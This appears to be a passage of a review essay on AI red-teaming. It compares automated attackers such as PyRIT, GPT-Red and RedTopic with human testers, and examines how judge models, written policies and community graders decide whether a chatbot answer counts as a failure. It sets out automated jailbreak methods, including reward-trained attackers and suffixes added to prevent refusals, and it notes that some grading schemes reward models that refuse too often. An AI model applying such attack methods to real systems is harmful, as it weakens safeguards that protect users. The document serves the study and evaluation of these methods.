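*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and manual attempts on the same challenges and found that automation had a higher success rate on most of them. Its advantage was clearest on tasks that required systematic search or pattern matching. Manual attempts sometimes did better on tasks that required creative reasoning or an unfamiliar approach. If users chose whether to automate, some of the difference may reflect their skill, since people who can write an attack program may also be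 better attackers.

Microsoft's team describes a different kind of work more than it reports a contrary result. Drawing on more than 100 products, Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the volume of testing had made fully manual work impractical. The team built an open-source tool called PyRIT, which rewrites prompts, runs known attacks and scores the answers. It can also repeat a prompt many times to estimate how often a failure occurs. Yet the team insists that people must stay involved to decide which risks matter, recognise kinds of harm that nobody has listed, and understand how an answer will strike a person from another culture.

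To test for gender bias, Microsoft's team sent an image generator prompts about a secretary and a boss without specifying either one's gender. It sent each prompt 50 times, which a program can do unaided, and then people labelled the gender of the figures in the pictures. In other tests, the team played users who were grieving or thinking of harming themselves. Microsoft was still working with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for what counts as a risky reply, so no program could yet have been given a reliable standard for judging the replies.

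Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast such harms with ordinary security flaws, which testers can usually reproduce, explain and rank by severity. This difference explains much of the disagreement. In GPT-Red's competition scenarios, the organisers had already chosen the job, the goal and the place for the attack, so the attacker only had to find wording that worked, which programs do very well. In the conversations with distressed users, the hard part was knowing what a bad answer looked like.

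However, Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that judge models work well for simple tasks, including spotting hate speech. That may be true for familiar abuse in plain words, but it is doubtful for coded language and new insults, many of which the best recent models still miss.

Task type doesn't fully explain the results either. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, people did better than an automated search on prompt injection, even though success there is very easy to check, but hundreds of people were compared with a single automated run. The number of people, the number of attempts and the age of the attacking model can each reverse a result. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) says the field has no standard definition of success, so two studies may be counting different things.

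### What people should keep doing

In practice, cost will largely determine how much of the attacker's work is automated. At 30 minutes per request, one person could need up to 120 hours to attack one product with Li and colleagues' 240 requests. A weekly test could therefore occupy three people full time. Li and colleagues describe human red-teaming as orders of magnitude more expensive than the automated attacks they ran.

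Automated screening can reduce the number of answers people need to review. In the same study, GPT-4o made a first pass over the automated attacks and marked answers it considered harmful. Human reviewers accepted 464 of these and rejected 166, often because the answer was incomplete or unrelated to the request. A random sample of 100 answers that GPT-4o had not marked contained no harmful ones, so reviewers could concentrate on the marked ones. But an attacker trained only on GPT-4o's verdicts would also have been rewarded for the 166 rejected answers.

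Red-teamers read a great deal of disturbing material, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say they need support and the freedom to step away. Automation could reduce the amount of this material they have to read. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* compares the work to content moderation, in which people remove harmful posts from online platforms, and argues for automation that protects both the workers' well-being and their expertise. If programs write all the attacks and people only approve the results, it's hard to see how new red-teamers will get the practice they need to become skilled.

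### Can an automated attacker discover a new topic?

GPT-Red found at least one new attack method, but it was pursuing old goals that OpenAI had given it, such as stealing data or deleting files. For continuous red-teaming with current news, an attacker would also have to find topics that people had only just begun to argue about.

*RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this problem. It reports that, of two earlier attackers trained against GPT-4o, one wrote mostly about hackers and the other mostly about assassins, although the second had received rewards for varied wording. On the paper's measures, this second attacker scored 0.21 for variety in words, almost the same as the 0.22 of the paper's own system, but 0.01 for variety in topics, against 0.14.

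To measure topics, they pass each attack and the target's answer through a guard model, a small language model trained to sort harmful text into categories. They then compare the guard model's embedding of the text with those of the most similar other attacks, using the same cosine measure as Ali and colleagues:

topic variety = 1 - average similarity to the nearest attacks

Two attacks with different wording but the same harmful purpose get similar embeddings, so writing both of them earns little.

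RedTopic, the attacker that Ding and colleagues trained, begins each attempt with a piece of everyday text, such as a Reddit post about an awkward mistake, and writes a harmful request that fits it. Its reward combines several scores, including how toxic the answer is and how much the topic differs from earlier ones. It takes the harmonic mean of these two, as F1 does with precision and recall, so a low score on either one pulls down the result. For example, if an answer scores 0.9 for toxicity but its topic scores only 0.1 for novelty, the combined score is 0.18, although the ordinary average is 0.5.

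Ding and colleagues report a 50% improvement over earlier methods on a score that credits each successful attack for its topic variety and divides by the number of attempts. They describe this as finding 50% more distinct weaknesses in 100 attempts, which slightly overstates the result because the score adds up distances between attacks and doesn't count topics. Still, the successful attacks were spread more evenly over 12 standard categories of harm than those of the other trained attackers. The ordinary posts were important to this result. When the researchers replaced them with bare topic headings, variety rose but far fewer attacks worked.

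These results don't show that RedTopic can find a topic absent from its model's training data. The posts came from fixed collections, such as 80,000 snippets from Reddit. The guard model learned its 12 categories before the experiment, and hate is only one of them, so an attacker could cover all 12 evenly without using a slur coined this year. A guard model trained without examples of the hostile sense of "harbour guest" might classify the phrase as a reference to hotels.

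The other trained attackers have the same limitation. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues trained theirs on harmful requests from a collection published in 2023. Their remedies, like Yun and colleagues' repairs and OpenAI's group of defenders, are meant to bring out more of what the attacker can already write.

The formula for training suggests why an attacker won't find a new topic by itself. The largest possible reward is 1, so training can multiply the probability of any prompt by at most e^(1/β), or about 22,000 when β is 0.1. If the untrained model had a one in a billion chance of writing a particular prompt about last week's scandal, the trained attacker would write it at most once in about 45,000 attempts, even if the prompt worked every time. For an event that happened after the model's training data ended, the starting chance could be far smaller.

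The obvious solution is to give the attacker a topic. Ding and colleagues note that the ordinary text could come from real interactions, and a team could also use this week's posts and headlines. An attacker with search access could find material itself. Either way, it might produce attacks on subjects absent from its model's training data, though the discovery would depend as much on the search, or on whoever chose the feed, as on the attacker.

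A team could measure how much recent posts help an automated attacker. It could take two identical attackers whose training data ended in February, then give one posts from the following September and the other posts from the previous September. People who follow the relevant communities would list the terms that had become contentious in between, without seeing either attacker's work. The team would then count how many of those terms each attacker used in a successful attack, and the same people would judge success. Both sets of posts would have to cover similar communities, or the choice of forum could explain any difference between the attackers.

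Until somebody runs such a test, it makes sense for people to supply new terms and their meanings, and for programs to write variations, try them on the product and look for wordings that get through. The list of terms still has to be long, because even thousands of extra prompts about the same few terms add little evidence.

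## Who decides whether an answer to a contentious prompt is a failure?

Programs can write thousands of prompts about a new term, but people still have to decide which answers are unacceptable. Software can't check this the way it can check whether GPT-Red stole a password, and two careful people may disagree about the same answer.

### One prompt, four answers

Suppose a user asks four chatbots whether the town should put up with the "harbour guests", the invented phrase used earlier for the refugees on the ferry. The first adopts the phrase and writes that harbour guests take everything and give nothing back. The second explains that some people use the phrase as an insult and describes what residents are arguing about. The third calls it a cruel name and argues that the refugees should stay. The fourth refuses to discuss the subject.

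Each row of the table applies a different written policy to those answers.

| An answer must... | Repeats it | Explains it | Takes a side | Refuses | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not demean a group | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | 25% |
| not contain a listed insult | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | 75% |
| not take sides in a political dispute | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | 50% |
| respond to any legitimate question | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 25% |

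The top and bottom policies give the same failure rate but fail different answers. The policy on listed insults grades answers with a blocklist, which favors models that refuse too often. A company that adopted all four policies would mark every answer as a failure, because it's hard to explain a word without using it.

Real policies differ in similar ways. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compares several moderation models, which companies use to filter text. The policy for Meta's Llama Guard 3 prohibits text that "demeans or dehumanizes" people because of personal characteristics, so a neutral explanation of a slur should pass. The policy for Google's ShieldGemma names racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, so it is unclear whether the same explanation would pass. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, has a category for toxic language and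 hate speech but does not define it.

### The same answers, different success rates

Researchers often leave these choices to others. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever the grading model labeled harmful.

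To see how much this matters, Wan and colleagues graded the same answers in eight ways. They sent 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set, to two older Llama models, adding computer-generated text designed to prevent a refusal. One grader searched for 37 phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry", and counted any answer containing none of them as a successful attack. Three were moderation models or classifiers, and four were GPT-4o with different grading prompts from published papers. One researcher also graded all 1,040 answers by hand.

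The researcher counted 48 successes, or 4.6%. The eight automated graders gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the Llama model. All eight agreed on 928 answers, but in nearly all of those the attack had clearly failed. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the researcher's 48 successes.

A grader can even get roughly the right total by flagging the wrong answers. OpenAI's Moderation service flagged 58 answers, not far from the researcher's 48, but only 13 answers were on both lists. Simple agreement also hides this problem, because a grader that never flagged anything would have matched the researcher on 95% of answers. Wan and colleagues therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

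kappa = (observed agreement - agreement expected by chance) / (1 - agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. OpenAI's service scored 0.21. The best grader, at 0.81, was GPT-4o with a prompt that included the grading criteria and required a yes-or-no verdict.

The choice of grader could also change which model looked safer. OpenAI's service gave attack success rates of 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3, while a classifier from HarmBench gave 4.4% and 1.9%. Grading by hand gave 4.2% and 5.0%, too close to tell which model was safer. OpenAI's service flagged many of Llama 3's refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons, and the HarmBench classifier missed much of Llama 3's misinformation.

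Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Two graders flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. Graders could judge the story differently depending on whether they asked if the model did what the user wanted or if the result could hurt anyone. Wan and colleagues' own criterion depended on the request. They counted steps towards building a weapon as a failure even if the steps wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it could cause harm.

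The success rate also depends on the cut-off. When GPT-4o scored harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% counting scores of 3 or more, and 1.3% counting only scores of 5.

A difference of a few percentage points between two published success rates may therefore come entirely from the grading. Large differences are less likely to. When the researchers altered the models' internals to suppress refusals, every grader put the success rate at 65% or more. The hand grades came from one person, and AdvBench consists mostly of obviously harmful requests. Graders might well disagree more about newly disputed words, but this experiment didn't test that.

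### What the testers look for

Whoever writes the testers' instructions also influences which answers are available to grade. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions varied in 13 ways, including their length and whether they defined harm. Some told testers to find any bad behaviour, while others named a single risk.

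The researchers then took instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail. This gave 45 sets of instructions. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set and tried them on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model graded the 20,812 usable results.

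| Instructions | Attack success rate, by attempt |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Broad / intermediate / specific risk | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

Some individual effects are larger than the averages. Against one target, GLM-5.2, instructions to look for physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% for instructions that named a narrower type of physical harm. Feffer and colleagues think the narrower requests triggered refusals. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best on average across the targets.

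The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker. Each of the five original exercises either had them or didn't, so something else about those exercises could explain the difference. The testers were also programs, and people might follow the same instructions differently. Still, changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, not far below the 1.31 for changing the target model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate can't be interpreted without knowing the instructions the testers were given.

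A team testing "harbour guest" could therefore give some testers the written policy and others only the phrase and its history. If the policy narrows what testers look for, those without it should find failures that the others miss.

### When most flags are wrong

Even with a settled policy, a judge model makes mistakes, and these mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 (2%) are real failures. The judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. It flags 16 failures and 49 of the 980 good answers, for a total of 65. The team sees a failure rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true rate, and about three-quarters of the flags are wrong.

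In general, if f is the true failure rate, h is the share of failures the judge catches and a is the share of good answers it wrongly flags:

reported rate = h × f + a × (1 - f)

A perfect chatbot would still get a reported failure rate of 5%. If the true failure rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the reported rate would rise only from 6.5% to 8%.

A team that knows h and a can work backwards:

true rate = (reported rate - a) / (h - a)

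Here, that gives (6.5 - 5) / (80 - 5), or 2%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a more elaborate method that builds both error rates into the estimate. This simpler correction is very sensitive to a. If the judge really flags 6% of good answers but the team believes it flags 5%, the true failure rate is about 0.7%, and the team will still calculate 2%. People would have to check about 1,800 good answers to measure a false-alarm rate near 5% to within one percentage point.

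People can also read all 65 flagged answers, which removes the false alarms but leaves the four failures that the judge missed. They would need to read about 490 of the other 935 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those four.

False alarms also accumulate when an automated attacker makes many attempts. If a test case counts as broken once the judge flags any answer, a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate will wrongly mark about 40% of cases as broken after ten independent tries and about 99% after 100. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that an attack making up to 10,000 attempts per request ranked best in one comparison, but worst after a correction for false alarms.

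That study compared four judge models with human labels and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance. However, people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals. The result is good evidence that judge models are unreliable on difficult answers to attacks, but not that they are this unreliable overall.

Judges also err in different directions. In *SARSteer* (2025), a human check of 500 answers found 43 false alarms and three missed failures. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then added a harmless comment, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous. A similar judge might well flag a careful explanation of a slur. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports 112 false alarms and two misses. But in *UDHRBench* (2026), a test about human rights, three judges missed violations more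 often than they raised false alarms, one of them by as much as 20 to one. A team therefore can't tell without checking whether its judge overcounts or undercounts failures.

### A judge that doesn't know the word either

A judge that doesn't recognise the hostile sense of "harbour guest" may pass an abusive answer, and the chatbot it grades may not recognise that sense either. If a user asks for a poster demanding that harbour guests leave the old town, the chatbot may interpret the request as a complaint about tourists and write the poster. If the judge interprets the poster the same way, the test records a success.

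A judge can miss many more of a chatbot's errors if both misunderstand the same terms. If each misunderstands 10 of 100 new terms, the overlap will be about one term if their gaps are unrelated and ten if their gaps are identical. The overlap is probably closer to ten, since new terms are missing from both sets of training data for the same reason.

Models from different companies share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common. When models judged other models' answers, they tended to overrate weaker models because they marked a wrong answer correct if they would have given it themselves.

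A judge also seems to do worse on questions beyond its own ability. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers, one of which had been improved with a user's feedback. The judges preferred the improved answer 87.7% of the time on questions where they could have improved an answer without feedback, and 72.2% of the time on the rest.

Adding more judges may not help much. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge assessed 59% of answers correctly overall, but only 30% of those that all the other judges got wrong. Even when all the judges agree, they may therefore be making the same mistake.

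The team could tell the judge what the phrase now means, but a judge doesn't always grade by the information it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models grade answers against a supplied reference, then replaced the reference with a false one. A good judge should still have graded by the false reference. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was random and from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was plausible. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% with random replacements.

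These results suggest that a recent judge will usually apply a new definition it is given. An older judge may have more trouble with an old word whose meaning has changed than with a new word, because it has learned no conflicting meaning for the new word. In either case, someone has to notice the change and write the definition.

### When the meaning depends on the speaker

A definition is less useful for a word whose meaning depends on who uses it. Some members of a community may reclaim a slur by using it to express pride or friendship, so the same sentence can be affectionate from one person and abusive from another.

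Chance and Chang tested how well models recognise reclaimed slurs. They used 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. The posts came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in which people from the affected communities judged how each slur was used. Chance and Chang compared the majority judgement with the verdicts of four general-purpose models (including GPT-4o), four moderation models and Google's older Perspective API.

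Kappa was between -0.10 and 0.30 across all the posts, so agreement was close to chance. It was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where only one model scored above zero, at 0.04. About 59% of the posts used a slur in a reclaimed way. Only two models were more accurate than a program that always answered "reclaimed", and both had extra definitions in their prompts. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, but its developers built it to judge requests to a chatbot, so it was poorly suited to social media posts.

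Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved the F1 scores of four models and lowered those of two. The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations, which began to include words from them, such as "pride" and "camaraderie". The models even used language from the definition of reclaimed use to explain why a post was derogatory. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, which Chance and Chang attribute to more lenient scoring of every post. But its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and only 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the definitions may have helped it distinguish them slightly.

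The comparison has two weaknesses that make the models look worse. The human graders had to assume that each writer belonged to the community in question, but the models were given this assumption only in the prompt with definitions, not in the basic prompt. The graders also agreed so little about whether uses of the n-word were reclaimed that their majority verdict was a very unreliable standard, which no model could be expected to match closely.

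Chance and Chang argue that neither a policy fixed in training nor definitions in a prompt can keep up with meanings that depend on the speaker or the date. They are right about the speaker when the text gives no clue to who wrote it. Their argument about dates is weaker for definitions in a prompt, because an operator can update them in minutes, though the operator may learn late that a meaning has changed.

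Testers can put the missing information into the prompt. One version might come from a refugee living on the ferry who wants a chant for their football team, which has named itself the Harbour Guests. Another might come from a rival fan who wants to mock the team's players for being refugees. The policy then has to state whether the chatbot should believe what users tell it about themselves, because an adaptive attacker can falsely claim to live on the ferry.

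### Graders from the affected communities

The people a word targets are more likely to know how others use it and how it feels to hear it. They can also recognise references that a program misses. For example, Perspective API gave a high toxicity score to a post that paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname, apparently because it contained the n-word.

But community members disagree with one another. Chance and colleagues measured agreement among their graders with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of people. The averages were 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word, while researchers usually consider 0.80 high. People agreed somewhat more on whether a post was derogatory (0.19 to 0.33). Some disagreements came from missing context. One person thought a post about "a lemonade moment" referred to Beyoncé, while another thought it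 was nonsense.

The graders had no training for the task and came from networks for people who work in AI, so graders from other groups might agree more often or less often. Chance and colleagues wanted to show that belonging to a community doesn't make one person a spokesperson for it, not to find a representative sample.

Recruiting them was slow. Sign-up stayed open for about six months, and 21 of the 54 people who responded finished. Each had about two weeks to grade 100 posts and received a $45 gift card. At that pace and price, getting six verdicts on each of the 360 answers in the weekly round described earlier would take about 22 people two weeks and cost roughly $970. A standing panel that gave only a pass or fail would be faster, since these graders answered up to seven questions about every post.

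Grading can also be distressing. Chance and colleagues encouraged graders to take breaks and let them stop at any time, so a much shorter deadline would remove some of that protection. Feffer and colleagues read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while reviewing the results of automated attacks, and they warn that such reviewers face much the same exposure as people who write attacks by hand. The material is also personal for graders who belong to the group it targets. A panel could reduce the burden by reading only disputed answers and a random sample of the rest.

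Even when people disagree this much, they can be better graders than a judge model, which is cheap and consistent but can be wrong every time. Three of the general-purpose models in Chance and Chang's experiment gave essentially identical reasons each time they saw the same post, but all three agreed poorly with the human majority. Human disagreement can also be useful, because an even split among six graders shows the team that the answer is disputed, which a single verdict from a judge would hide.

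People also agree much more on some questions than others. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, hired graders used a written five-point scale to rate how far a model had complied with a harmful request. The researchers checked 90 of these grades and agreed with the graders on whether the response was harmful in 95% of cases. That was easier to judge than whether a slur was friendly, and the graders had first passed a quiz on the scale.

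### What a written policy can settle

A written policy can settle whether a refusal counts as a failure, whether an explanation may quote an insult, and whether instructions that wouldn't work count as harmful. It can also set the cut-off on a judge's scale and specify what graders should assume about an unknown speaker. If graders still disagree under such a policy, they are more likely to have a real difference of opinion.

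A policy can't make people feel the same about a word, prove that its own values are right, or supply facts that nobody has checked. Wan and colleagues note that a grader may be unable to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false, however clear the criteria are. In practice, the company that runs the chatbot usually decides what counts as a failure by writing the policy and choosing the graders, within whatever limits the law sets. Chance and Chang suggest giving communities a say in the policy and sending answers that depend on context to human reviewers.

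The company must also decide what to do with a split vote. Suppose six people grade 100 answers. All six reject four answers, and 14 answers get at least one rejection. The failure rate is 4% if a failure requires a unanimous vote and 14% if one objection is enough. Neither rule is simply correct, but a company that chooses the rule after seeing the votes can pick the failure rate it prefers.
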